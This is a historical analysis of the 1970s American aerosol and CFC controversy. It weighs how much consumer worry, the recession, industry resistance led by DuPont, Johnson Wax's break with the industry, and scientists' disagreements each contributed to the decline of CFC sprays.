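The real figure must lie between these extremes, because companies did change propellants. Even before Molina and Rowland published their paper, some fillers had begun switching to hydrocarbon gases and others had found ways to use less propellant. No yearly count of CFC cans is available to show how far these changes had gone by 1977.

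### How the warning reached shoppers

Americans had many chances to hear that sprays might be dangerous. After the chemists' press conference in September 1974, coverage soon spread beyond science news. On 1 February 1975, about 43 million people watched an episode of the television comedy *All in the Family* that brought up the danger of spray cans. Later that month *Business Week* ran an article on why aerosols were under attack, and in the autumn a magazine for teachers covered the issue. Many national reporters also came when Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it was giving up CFCs.

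The coverage was mixed. *Aerosol danger in doubt*, a news report from Washington in May 1976, repeated a story in the weekly *National Observer* that the threat to the ozone layer might be a myth. The *Observer* expected the Academy to find no immediate danger to human life.

Sprays also drew complaints unrelated to ozone. The Press' *Aerosol Sprays* (1975) reported one group's argument that sprays could be harmful because they released fine chemical particles in confined spaces such as bathrooms. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the CPSC to require explosion-proof cans, but the commission found too little evidence that exploding cans were an unreasonable risk.

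Before anyone raised the question of ozone, *Aerosol Propellants Technical Service Summary* (Scott, 1973), an internal report on the propellant business, described the withdrawal of one propellant, vinyl chloride, amid mounting evidence that it was toxic. Somebody who switched to a roll-on in 1975 could therefore have been worried about their lungs rather than the stratosphere, and sales figures don't distinguish between the two motives.

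Several writers have nevertheless credited the public with much of the decline. Hoffmann and Klauder thought it likely resulted from public concern about health and the environment, together with an intensive advertising campaign in 1977 in which the industry promoted other ways of dispensing its products. They did not try to estimate how much each contributed. *Resources* attributed the 1975 fall to "adverse publicity". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, concluded that the market moved faster than the political system and that consumer pressure reduced demand for CFCs in sprays.

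None of these accounts supports the claim with a survey of shoppers. Maxwell and Briscoe cite a book about the controversy and press reports, and the other two give no evidence about motives. The explanation is plausible because sales fell soon after repeated bad news, but all three accounts may rest on that observation.

Roberts asked a panel about the decline of sprays, but only in the early 1980s. More members attributed the decline to consumers' belief that sprays were bad than to new legislation. However, most of the panel worked for Johnson Wax or its suppliers, and they were discussing the future of sprays in general.

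In October 1975 Lubkin described the reaction to the warning as widespread, but the examples were environmentalists, legislators and companies. Their actions are poor evidence of what ordinary shoppers did. Even a poll showing that most Americans had heard of the ozone problem would not settle this, since people can know and worry about a danger without changing what they buy.

### Recession, price and a full market

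The first fall in can production came too early for the ozone warning to explain most of it. Fillers produced 180 million fewer cans in 1974 than in 1973, but the warning reached the general public only at the end of September. It could account for the whole drop only if production had fallen by about a quarter in the last three months of the year. The recession that began in late 1973 is a better explanation, because spray deodorants and hair sprays were conveniences and often had cheaper substitutes.

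The effects of the recession and the ozone publicity are much harder to separate in 1975. The recession was at its worst early in the year, just as the publicity was spreading, and production of aerosol cans fell by 368 million, the largest drop of the decade. Both would have reduced sales of personal-care sprays, since a family could have switched to a cheaper roll-on deodorant either to save money or out of worry about ozone.

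The recession is a weaker explanation for the later decline. The economy began to recover in the spring of 1975, but production of aerosol cans fell again in 1976 and 1977. Some people who had switched to roll-ons to save money may have liked them and kept using them. But if lack of money had been the main cause, at least some of the lost sales should have come back by 1977.

Other countries offer a rough test, because the recession reached most of the industrial world. Roberts estimated how many cans the average person used in each half of the decade:

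| Country | 1970–75 | 1975–80 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Canada | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Sweden | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| West Germany | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Britain | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The British bought many more sprays despite their recession, so hard times alone did not make people give them up. Use fell in Canada and Sweden, where governments restricted CFCs in response to the ozone warning, which fits the idea that concern about ozone reduced sales. France fits less well, since use also fell there and it was not among the early countries to act. The comparison is also rough because Roberts had to rely on Johnson Wax's own estimates where trade figures were missing, and because sales still had more room to grow in countries such as Italy than in the United States.

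Market saturation may explain why American aerosol production stopped growing, but not why it then fell by a quarter. Production grew by about 15 percent a year between 1961 and 1969, but by only about 3 percent a year from then until 1973. Roberts fitted an S-shaped growth curve to these figures, with a ceiling of 2,902 million cans. That is exactly what the industry produced in 1973, so we cannot use the curve to determine whether sales would have kept rising without the ozone scare.

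Price could also have reduced CFC use even if the number of sprays stayed the same. Propane and isobutane were among the cheapest propellants available, and switching to them eventually saved Johnson Wax millions of dollars, according to SC Johnson's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. Products without CFCs were usually cheaper for customers too.

But hydrocarbons had been cheap for years, and most household sprays already used them. Makers of hair spray and deodorant had stayed with CFCs because hydrocarbons burn, and people sprayed these products on themselves. The saving gave companies a reason to accept the change, but something else must have persuaded them to make it in the mid-1970s. The publicity and the prospect of regulation are the obvious candidates.

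### Before the ban, but after the announcement

The 40 percent fall, often described as coming before the ban, did come before its first deadline in October 1978. But the government had announced in October 1976 that it would phase out nonessential uses, so every company that sold CFC sprays knew throughout 1977 that a rule was coming.

CFC use also fell steeply that year. World sales of the two gases as propellants dropped by 180 million pounds, or 19 percent, between 1976 and 1977, while American can production fell by only 6 percent. The association's figures do not separate American sales from the rest, and part of the drop was probably Canadian, because companies there had agreed to halve their use of CFCs in sprays by the end of 1977. But even if only half of the drop was American, that would be about 90 million pounds, more than two fifths of the whole American fall since 1973.

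The EPA's estimate that American sprays produced 28 percent of world CFC emissions in 1975 also suggests that much of the decline came late. Twenty-eight percent of the manufacturers' estimate of world releases is about 465 million pounds, compared with 486 million pounds of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1973. A fall of only 21 million pounds in the first two years would leave most of the decline for 1976 and 1977. However, the two estimates may not cover quite the same emissions, and some of the gas that sprays released in 1975 came from cans filled in 1974.

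A company that expected to lose its propellant in 1978 had good reason to introduce a pump or a hydrocarbon spray in 1977 and persuade its customers to like it. The advertising that Hoffmann and Klauder describe also took place in 1977. People who bought a pump because of an advertisement reduced CFC use, but they were following the companies' lead rather than putting pressure on them.

The government's warning labels appeared in 1977, too late to have contributed much to the fall in spray sales. An industry witness told a Nevada Assembly committee in April 1975 that not all sprays used CFCs, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). But before the labels appeared, shoppers often had no easy way to tell which sprays did. Some cautious shoppers probably stopped buying sprays altogether, including ones that did no harm to ozone.

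If people had avoided sprays because of CFCs, some might have started buying them again once the CFCs were gone. In 1979, the first full year after manufacturers had to stop making most CFC sprays, production rose to 2,398 million cans, 12 percent more than in 1977. But it fell back to 2,162 million in 1980, so the recovery is weak evidence that shoppers had regained their trust.

### How much credit shoppers deserve

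Yearly production of aerosol sprays fell by 427 million cans between 1974 and 1976, which is a rough upper limit on how many cans a year people gave up because of ozone. Most of the fall came after the warning reached the public and before the government announced the phaseout.

The lost cans would have contained about 75 million pounds of CFCs if they were an ordinary mix of sprays, and about 137 million if they were all CFC sprays. American emissions fell by 211 million pounds, so the lost cans account for between a third and two thirds of the decline. The share is probably in the upper part of that range, because the losses were concentrated in hair sprays and deodorants. But the recession must have caused some of the lost sales, especially in 1975.

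This calculation leaves out people who kept buying sprays but chose brands without CFCs. It also leaves out companies that changed their propellant for fear of losing customers, which is a form of public pressure even if the customers never noticed the change. Companies that changed it because they expected a federal rule were responding to regulators, but the resulting products would have been the same, and many companies probably had both reasons.

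It is reasonable to attribute roughly a third to a half of the fall in CFC use to consumers who were worried about ozone, including the cuts companies made to keep them as customers. On the evidence, the share could also be smaller. Either way, consumers did more than the expert-led account implies, but the 40 percent figure greatly overstates what they did on their own.

Monthly shop sales from 1973 to 1978, broken down by product, price and propellant, would narrow the range considerably. The most useful comparison would be between hair sprays with and without CFCs. A recession should have reduced sales of both, while fear for the ozone layer should have reduced sales of the CFC brands more, at least once their rivals began to advertise the difference. Surveys that asked the same households what they had bought and why, before mentioning ozone, would help to separate concern about ozone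 from a wish to save money. Company records of when each firm decided to change its propellant would also be needed, because a decision made in the summer of 1975 is much better evidence of pressure from customers than one made after October 1976.

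## How did the industry resist, and why did it split?

Chemical firms made the CFCs used in hair spray, other manufacturers supplied the cans and valves, fillers combined the gas with the product, and consumer brands sold it. The ozone warning threatened all of these companies as long as shoppers distrusted every spray. But only the chemical firms needed the propellant to be a CFC, and in June 1975 Johnson Wax, one of the larger brands, stopped using CFCs and advertised the change.

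### Who needed the gas

Nineteen companies made CFCs in 1975, six of them American. DuPont, which sold its CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. About half of all CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into sprays.

A worried shopper could give up sprays or choose one with a different propellant, and the two choices hurt different businesses:

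| Business | Shopper buys a roll-on or pump | Shopper buys a spray without CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| CFC makers | Lose the sale | Lose the sale |
| Can and valve makers | Lose the sale, unless they also make pumps | Keep the sale |
| Fillers | Lose the sale, unless they can fill the new package | Keep the sale if they convert their equipment |
| Consumer brands | Keep the customer if they sell the alternative | Keep the customer if they change the gas |

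DuPont sold CFCs, so it lost as much business when a hair spray switched to isobutane as when people stopped buying it. Makers of cans and valves stood to lose mainly if people gave up sprays altogether, since it mattered little to them which gas went inside.

Brands had the most freedom to change propellants, but hydrocarbons are flammable, which made the switch harder for hair sprays and deodorants than for polishes. When a laboratory tested aerosols in 1969, some hair sprays would not catch fire while others burned like a torch, and the warning labels did not always match the hazard. *Consumer Reports* described the fire danger in May 1974.

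DuPont wanted a substitute that it could make itself. One of its researchers described the search in a talk to the perfume and cosmetics trade, Ward's *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976). The first candidates, FC-22 and FC-142b, were close relatives of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that contained hydrogen. Hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere attacks that hydrogen, as in this reaction with FC-22:

CHF₂Cl + OH → CF₂Cl + H₂O

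Most of the gas should therefore break down before it could carry chlorine into the stratosphere. DuPont had formulated all the major spray products with the two gases, but FC-142b was flammable. Any new propellant also needed long safety tests, a cheap manufacturing process and a supply of raw materials. Ward called the work a contingency plan and saw no good reason yet to stop using the existing gases. In 1975 a brand could stop using CFCs by buying cheap hydrocarbons from another supplier, but DuPont had no replacement ready to sell.

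### The case for waiting

At the Nevada hearing on 30 April 1975, a committee considered a bill to ban aerosol cans in the state from 1980, whatever their propellant. Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division told the committee that nobody had proved the ozone theory and that researchers needed two or three years to test it, until the end of 1977 at the latest. He warned that if legislators acted on a theory, they might have to undo the law later. He also argued that a ban in Nevada would have no effect because the state released only one-sixteenth of 1 percent of the world's CFCs. Coffman said DuPont would voluntarily withdraw the products if the studies showed that they harmed ozone.

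Damon Pohl, who managed a plant in Sparks that filled cans of hair spray and rug cleaner, said the bill would put the plant out of business. It employed about 35 people and produced 14 million units. Pohl's fear was realistic because the bill covered every aerosol can. It would have been much less realistic under a ban on CFCs alone, because the plant could have used another gas.

Elsewhere, a DuPont spokesman used much larger numbers, saying that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. These figures described the size of the industries rather than the cost of banning sprays. The EPA later expected the ban to cost the aerosol industry a yearly amount equivalent to only 2 to 3 percent of that $8 billion. Some workers would certainly lose their jobs, but nobody could tell from the total how many.

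Coffman's point about Nevada was correct, but most states could have made a similar one. The makers wanted Congress to decide instead. According to Ward, they supported a federal bill that would expand research and require a finding of probable harm before any restriction. Wanting a federal decision was reasonable because the problem was global, and it would also have spared the makers a separate fight in every state.

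On 30 June 1975 DuPont ran a nearly full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, which Lubkin quotes. The company said there was "no experimental evidence" that CFCs had depleted the ozone layer, and that waiting three years for better information would have no significant effect. It said it was prepared to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

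The statement about evidence was accurate but uninformative. The ozone loss the theory predicted up to 1975 was too small to detect, so researchers would have found no clear loss whether the theory was right or wrong.

The pledge had the same difficulty. If DuPont meant to wait for an observed loss, three years of research were very unlikely to produce one. The Academy arguably provided a well-supported forecast in September 1976, if that was enough, but DuPont could reply that the Academy itself had advised waiting up to two more years, and it kept making the gas. According to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company's strategy, it was still pointing out in 1979, after the American ban on sprays, that nobody had ever detected any depletion. If the pledge required detection, DuPont could have gone on producing CFCs for decades without breaking it.

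The makers had a stronger case when they argued that a short delay would do little harm. Ward reported a calculation that postponing action until 1978 would lower ozone by at most an extra 0.5 percent, counting CFC use worldwide. The effect would peak in the mid-1980s and then fade. American sprays alone would account for just over 0.1 percent. The Academy's own figure for a two-year delay was lower, although it assumed that the world would only halve its emissions, so DuPont was not understating the harm.

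Ward compared the 0.1 percent to moving about eight miles south, because there is naturally less ozone overhead nearer the equator. That makes a short delay sound trivial. On the same scale, however, the 7 percent loss expected from continued use would be like moving roughly 500 miles. (The speaker at Logan who put it at 84 miles was comparing skin cancer rates, which also rise towards the equator because the sun is higher.)

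A delay would do little harm only if the makers stopped at the end of it. A magazine article in the Nevada file reported that DuPont was spending more than $100 million on a plant in Corpus Christi, Texas, that would double the company's Freon output by 1980. The plant would have made it more expensive to stop later, though it does not prove bad faith, since refrigerators and air conditioners also used CFCs.

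Ward also argued that the chemistry was incomplete. Measurements of hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere had differed sharply from the predictions, and chlorine nitrate, which the early models had left out, might interrupt the reactions that destroyed ozone. The objection was serious enough that the Academy postponed its report, due in about April 1976, to deal with the new findings. Ward expected these findings to reduce the predicted ozone loss, but the Academy's best estimate still matched the task force's.

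The makers got roughly the time they had asked for. Coffman had promised answers by the end of 1977, and the agencies did not issue their final rule until March 1978.

### Research and publicity

DuPont began asking what happened to CFCs before Molina and Rowland did. In 1972 it invited the world's manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons. In the invitation, quoted in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), DuPont noted that nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons escaped into the air each year and said it would be prudent to study their effects on plants and animals.

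Ward counted Lovelock's measurements among the results of the industry's early research. Other scientists in the programme found that CFCs had no effect on smog and that energetic ultraviolet light could split them. Early in 1974 the researchers therefore knew that CFCs might release chlorine high in the atmosphere, but they expected the chlorine to return harmlessly to the oceans. They had most of Molina and Rowland's argument but had missed chlorine's reaction with ozone.

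After the warning, the nineteen makers paid for a larger programme under a panel headed by Frank Bower of DuPont. Ward put its budget at more than $1.5 million for 1975 and over $5 million for three years. The federal government spent $14.2 million on related research in the 1975 fiscal year. The industry's money went to outside laboratories for work such as measuring reaction rates, searching the stratosphere for the breakdown products of CFCs, and developing an instrument to detect chlorine monoxide (ClO), the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. An Academy panel had listed several of the same measurements as priorities. The research was useful regardless of what the companies hoped to learn, because the results could have confirmed the theory as easily as refuted it.

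Andersen and colleagues write that the industry also worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for ozone research. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's statement that the makers supported a bill to expand it. Companies may have acted differently from one another, and Andersen and colleagues rely here on later histories of the controversy rather than on company records.

The publicity was much cruder than the research. It came partly from bodies with neutral-sounding names, such as the Aerosol Education Bureau and the Council on Atmospheric Sciences, and The Oxford Scientist, a student magazine, compares it to the tobacco industry's campaigns. The chemist Harold Schiff recalled that the industry challenged each step of the theory, saying there was no proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they released chlorine there or that the chlorine was destroying ozone. *Ozone*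 (2012), a set of extracts from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*, quotes Schiff's judgement that evidence defeated all three claims in 1975 and 1976. The balloon flights did show that CFCs reached the stratosphere, and they provided strong evidence that CFCs released chlorine there. But nobody had measured a loss of ozone, so Schiff went too far on the third claim if "proof" meant such a measurement.

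Aerosol companies also paid a British professor to tour the United States while the Academy was reviewing the evidence, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*. SuperSummary's guide names him as Richard Scorer and says he disparaged the scientists who had raised the alarm. Scorer argued that human activities were too small to affect the atmosphere.

Scorer's argument was weak, though not because the industry paid him. Lovelock's measurements had already shown that human activity was changing the air as far away as Antarctica, and even a small quantity of a catalyst can do great damage. The industry raised a better question about volcanoes, which also emit chlorine. A natural source much larger than the human one would have undermined the theory, as the IMOS task force had acknowledged, but the companies' own research on volcanoes was inconclusive.

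Some of the campaign was personal. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were working for the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB. In July 1975, about two weeks after the DuPont advertisement, a chemical trade magazine reportedly quoted the company's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". *Du Pont* gives the quotation, but *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an article by the environmental campaign group EIA, attributes a similar remark only to a senior official. The quotation seems out of character for Shapiro, whom Maxwell and Briscoe describe as a lawyer who thought that fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. If he did say it, DuPont's promise to follow the evidence is harder to believe.

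Makovsky, a publicist who took part in the campaign, later said that its real purpose was to give the industry time to find a propellant without CFCs. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate denial, takes this from a 1985 study of public relations. Makovsky claimed that the ban would have come much sooner without the campaign. Publicists have an interest in exaggerating their influence, and the agencies had their own reasons for waiting until the Academy reported. But the admission shows that at least some people in the industry expected to lose CFC sprays while telling the public that the danger was unproven.

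The campaign may have confused newspaper readers more than it influenced the Academy. When the Academy published its findings in September 1976, the *New York Times* reported that it recommended curbs on aerosols, while a *Washington Post* headline said that it opposed a ban. Both accounts were understandable, since the report backed the theory but advised delay. New Statesman (2012) blames the furore and lingering doubts for weakening the Academy's conclusions, but the new chemistry better explains its caution.

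### Why Johnson Wax left

On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, the chief executive of Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), announced that the company had removed all CFCs from its production lines that day. Johnson Wax was the fifth-largest American manufacturer of sprays, according to the online chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company explained the decision in full-page advertisements and planned new labels telling customers that its cans had no "freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer".

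The word "claimed" committed Johnson Wax to very little, since the company said only that its scientists thought the hypothesis might be correct. DuPont had the same incomplete evidence and wanted to wait. Unlike Johnson Wax, which was changing an ingredient, it was being asked to give up a product.

SC Johnson presents the decision as a matter of principle, saying Johnson felt that the evidence was clearly mounting. One executive argued that the company should wait for a longer study, and the head of another firm shouted that Johnson would "ruin" the industry. The company left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative to CFCs. It also stopped selling antiperspirants in Britain, where it led the market.

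Independent accounts support the main events but suggest the decision was less abrupt. Maxwell and Briscoe say that Johnson Wax intended to phase out CFCs, not that it finished doing so that day. If the company really did remove CFCs from its American production lines at once, it must either have converted the lines beforehand or have had few CFC products left to convert. The second probably explains at least part of it, because most waxes, cleaners and other household sprays already used different gases. Giving up CFCs was probably cheap for the company in the United States and more expensive abroad.

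Johnson Wax eventually saved money by using propane and isobutane, but that cannot explain the timing, since both had been cheap for years. A more immediate commercial reason was that worried shoppers who could not tell one spray from another might stop buying the company's harmless polishes too. Its advertisements pointed out that many aerosols contained no CFCs, which protected its own products and directed suspicion at other companies' cans. This would also explain the rival's anger. Johnson may still have been sincere, and giving up a leading position in Britain is evidence that he was, but in the company's largest market acting on principle was also good for profits.

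### From worried shoppers to lost orders

Labels like Johnson Wax's let worried customers switch brands instead of giving up sprays. A company that kept using CFCs could now lose sales to its direct competitors, which it could prevent by changing the propellant. A company's switch had a much larger effect than a single shopper's. A brand that sold 10 million cans a year, each with about 5 ounces of propellant, used some 3 million pounds of CFCs. When it switched, its CFC supplier lost the whole order, including the gas for cans bought by people who had never heard of the ozone layer.

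Mennen and Gillette followed Johnson Wax, according to Andersen and colleagues. Both sold personal-care products, which used three quarters of the CFC propellant, so their decisions probably removed more gas than Johnson Wax's. But ozone was not the only reason to change, since Gillette was already looking for blends to replace the pure CFC propellant in some of its foreign products in the first half of 1973, a year before the warning, according to an internal Union Carbide report.

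Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the brands' departure put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. If DuPont sold about half of its CFCs for sprays, as the industry did overall, the business at risk was around half of its propellant sales. Even a few determined shoppers could have contributed to a loss that large, as long as the brands believed there might be more of them.

The split also weakened the industry's case in Washington. In April 1975 a chemist from Pohl's plant told the Nevada committee that nobody had perfected an alternative to the aerosol can. After June, regulators could point to a major manufacturer that still sold sprays and had changed only the gas.

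The breakaway brands' departure made a ban easier to impose, but American sprays still released nearly 60 percent as much CFC in 1977, the year before the ban, as in 1973. Those figures do not support Andersen and colleagues' claim that the brands advertised so successfully that almost every American company had stopped using CFCs before the ban.

DuPont did not have time to bring a new propellant to market as customers left and regulation approached. A spokesman complained that the government's timetable left the company without a short-term replacement. In 1976 Shapiro, who took a more cooperative approach to government, had told a senior executive to help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA then unexpectedly used that law against CFC sprays.

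The American makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had more factories than they needed, so for over a decade they could not raise their prices faster than inflation. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case, asks why DuPont did not use science, innovation and cooperation with government to solve the problem in the early 1970s, as it eventually did. Part of the answer is that a ban on CFC sprays mainly created business for the suppliers of cheap hydrocarbons, because sprays could use propane and isobutane, and the substitutes that DuPont had identified by the late 1970s were too toxic or too expensive. The wider controls that DuPont came to support in 1986 promised a market for new refrigerants that it could make and sell at a higher price.

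## Were scientists more alarmed than the public?

Johnson Wax and the brands that followed it gave up CFCs partly because they thought their customers were worried. In the expert-led account, the worry came mainly from experts. A few atmospheric chemists did take the danger more seriously than most Americans in 1974, but many of their colleagues disagreed. When psychologists asked experts and lay people to rank common hazards in 1976, the experts placed spray cans lower than any lay group did.

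"Alarm" can mean knowing about the ozone warning, thinking it serious, giving it priority over other problems, or changing one's behaviour because of it. Each needs separate evidence, since a person can think the warning serious while caring far more about unemployment and still using hair spray. Scientists and the public can also be far apart on one and close on another. Americans in the 1970s had many chances to hear the warning, and they bought about a quarter fewer sprays, though not only because of ozone. Neither fact shows how serious they thought the danger was or how they ranked it against other dangers.

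### Thirty hazards in order

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), three psychologists working in Eugene, Oregon, compared how four groups judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from smoking and nuclear power to skiing and spray cans. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a US Department of Energy teaching guide that reprints some of the answers, dates the research to 1976, the year the Academy reported and the agencies announced the phaseout.

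The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation; college students; and members of a service club called the Active Club. The experts were people who assessed risks professionally. Each person put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times the risk. The psychologists then ranked the items by each group's average score. In *Perceived risk* (1981), a later paper by the same three, spray cans came out as follows:

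| Group | Rank of spray cans (1st = riskiest of 30) |
|---|---|
| Students | 13th |
| League of Women Voters | 14th |
| Active Club | 23rd |
| Experts | 26th |

The rankings seem to show the opposite of the expert-led account, with ordinary people worried about sprays and experts relaxed. But lay people also disagreed among themselves, and the Active Club ranked sprays ten places away from the students and only three from the experts. Ranks are also relative, so sprays may be lower on the experts' list partly because the experts ranked electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher than the lay groups did.

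A larger problem is that the experts knew about risk in general, but the psychologists had not chosen them for their knowledge of the atmosphere. Their scores followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. For the 25 hazards with a technical estimate of annual deaths, the correlation between deaths and judged risk was 0.92 among the experts (1 would be a perfect match), 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students.

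An expert who judged risk by deaths had little reason to rank sprays highly, because nearly all the predicted harm lay decades ahead and most of the extra skin cancers would not be fatal. A risk assessor could therefore rank spray cans 26th while accepting Molina and Rowland's argument and supporting a ban.

The lay groups' answers are just as hard to interpret, because "spray cans" could have made people think of explosions, fires or lung damage as well as ozone. A student who ranked sprays 13th may have been thinking about any of these.

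The publicity may have raised the lay rankings too. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) explain in *Facts vs. Fears*, so merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more dangerous. That might explain why Americans thought sprays were dangerous after two years of publicity, but it does not mean they were wrong.

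Repeating the survey after the CFCs had gone is one way to look for the influence of ozone. In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the Oregon team's earlier version of the study, published in 1978, with 83 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). They copied the original instructions as closely as they could, asking people to consider the risk of dying, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. Spray cans ranked 21st, with a score of 23 against an average of 30 for all the hazards. The overall order of the hazards had barely changed since the 1970s.

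Sprays may have fallen from the League's 14th place to 21st in 2013 because the ozone warning had once made them seem more dangerous. But the people surveyed had changed as well as the cans, and the change in people alone could produce the same fall, since the Active Club had already ranked sprays 23rd in 1976. The 2013 respondents who judged benefits instead of risks scored only smoking and food colouring lower than spray cans, which fits the regulators' view of sprays as nonessential.

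### Dread and the unknown

To find out what lay people were judging besides the number of deaths, the Oregon psychologists asked all four groups to rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily and how soon it would harm them. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. People who thought a risk was voluntary, for example, usually thought it was well known and controllable too. The psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines overlapping ratings into a few scores, and found that two scores were enough to summarize the ratings.

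The first of these scores, dread, is high for hazards that could kill many people at once, that are likely to be fatal, and that people fear at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, involuntary, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed to them. In later studies, the ninth characteristic, personal control, correlated with dread.

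Nobody asked the four groups to rate ozone loss itself. The forecasts of the time nevertheless suggest roughly how it would have scored:

| Characteristic | Ozone loss as a newspaper reader of 1975 might have seen it |
|---|---|
| Voluntary? | No, other people's sprays did most of the damage |
| Immediate? | No, most of the harm was decades away |
| Known to those exposed? | Hardly, since the loss was invisible |
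| Known to science? | Only partly |
| New? | Yes |
| Controllable? | A hat helps, but one person cannot protect the ozone layer |
| Catastrophic? | Gradual, but worldwide |
| Dreaded? | Cancer is, a thinner ozone layer perhaps not |
| Fatal? | Rarely, apart from melanoma |

Ozone loss would score high on unknown risk, but its score for dread depends on how people pictured it. Occasional extra cases of treatable skin cancer are not very frightening, but losing the whole ozone layer, which protects life on land, is. None of the forecasts made in the 1970s came close to predicting that.

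The difference matters because dread was much more closely linked to lay people's judgements of risk. The psychologists could predict the League's and students' risk scores almost perfectly from those groups' ratings of dread and deadliness and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Like ozone loss, nuclear power was involuntary, delayed and unfamiliar, but people could imagine a single accident killing thousands, and both groups ranked it first of the 30. This pattern suggests that being new and invisible would not have been enough to make ozone loss alarming. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

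Dread may also be the wrong emotion to look for. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, held four focus groups about threats to nature before designing a survey. Participants talked about sadness, anger, disgust and frustration, and some came close to tears, but nobody mentioned fear for themselves. If Americans in the 1970s felt similarly about the ozone layer, a scale built around personal danger would have missed much of their concern. But the focus groups took place two decades later, when people were more used to thinking about global environmental damage.

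McDaniels and his colleagues also avoided the ambiguity of "spray cans" by listing aerosol cans, the emission of ozone-depleting gases, and ozone depletion separately among their 65 items. To test whether experts were more worried about ozone than the public was, a survey in 1976 would have needed to list these separately too, and to include a sample of atmospheric chemists.

### How scientists disagreed

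Until late 1973, neither scientists nor the public were worried about CFCs. Lovelock had measured CFC-11 to trace how air moves between the northern and southern hemispheres. When he reported his results that year, he wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", a remark that Lawrence Hall of Science quotes in *A Mystery Solved*, a chapter of a school textbook. Schummer (2020) points out in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that nobody imagined something so inert could be a threat.

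One typical mistake of experts, according to Slovic and his colleagues, is being slow to detect chronic, cumulative effects. Their example is acid rain from coal-burning power stations, which researchers noticed long after they had recognised the danger of accidents in coal mines. CFCs fit this pattern well, since companies had been selling them for about forty years before anyone worked out what they might do to ozone.

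The warning then divided scientists. Rowland thought the evidence justified a ban and said so in public, which many of his colleagues disliked. *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012) reports that hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and that industry groups did not invite him for twelve years. UCI News, published by his own university, also describes fierce opposition from other academic chemists. NRDC's *Remembering Sherry Rowland* says that scientific societies shunned him to avoid controversy, while the public responded to his warning. The NRDC was his ally and had campaigned for the ban, so it may overstate public support. If its account is even partly right, some scientists were slower to react than the public.

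Some of this opposition was to scientists campaigning, which a chemist could object to while accepting the calculation. The number of missed invitations cannot show how many chemists held that view, but it does show that Rowland's alarm was not typical of his profession.

In 1976 Rowland took seriously the argument that chlorine nitrate might protect the ozone layer, and announced that his own estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 percent too high. The British newspaper *The Observer* declared that the aerosol scare might be over. Two months later he found a mistake in the new calculation. Brooks fairly blames him for publicising the result before he had checked it thoroughly or let other scientists review it. But the episode also counts against the idea that he was a campaigner who ignored inconvenient evidence.

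The Academy's committee was less alarmed than Rowland and disagreed with him mainly about how soon to act. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) calls the committee's conclusions "devastating", but that word fits its support for the theory better than its advice to wait.

Lovelock was more doubtful than the committee. He complained of Rowland and Molina's "missionary" zeal and called for a "bit of British caution". He was still doubtful in the summer of 1980, nearly two years after the American ban took effect, when the United States was pressing European governments to follow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent* reported that he and the environmental writer Michael Allaby thought a ban premature. They accepted that there might be a danger and that a ban might become necessary, but thought both the loss of ozone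 and the harm from a little more ultraviolet light were too uncertain to justify one yet.

Lovelock and Allaby also thought the world had its priorities wrong. They named the destruction of tropical forests, overpopulation and nuclear war as real threats, and found it curious that governments had passed laws against a purely theoretical one. They feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Their list helps explain how a scientist could take environmental damage seriously without worrying about spray cans. It is weaker as an argument against the ban, because giving up a propellant was far easier than protecting forests and did not stop anyone from protecting them.

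The two men said that other scientists were suppressing their view. One journal had commissioned an article from them and then rejected it on the advice of American referees, and another editor had declined an offer. The *Monitor* accepted the charge, but referees also advise rejecting poor articles, and *New Scientist* had just published the two men. Rowland and Lovelock were on opposite sides, yet each had some reason to feel that his profession was against him, which suggests that scientists did not agree on how alarmed to be.

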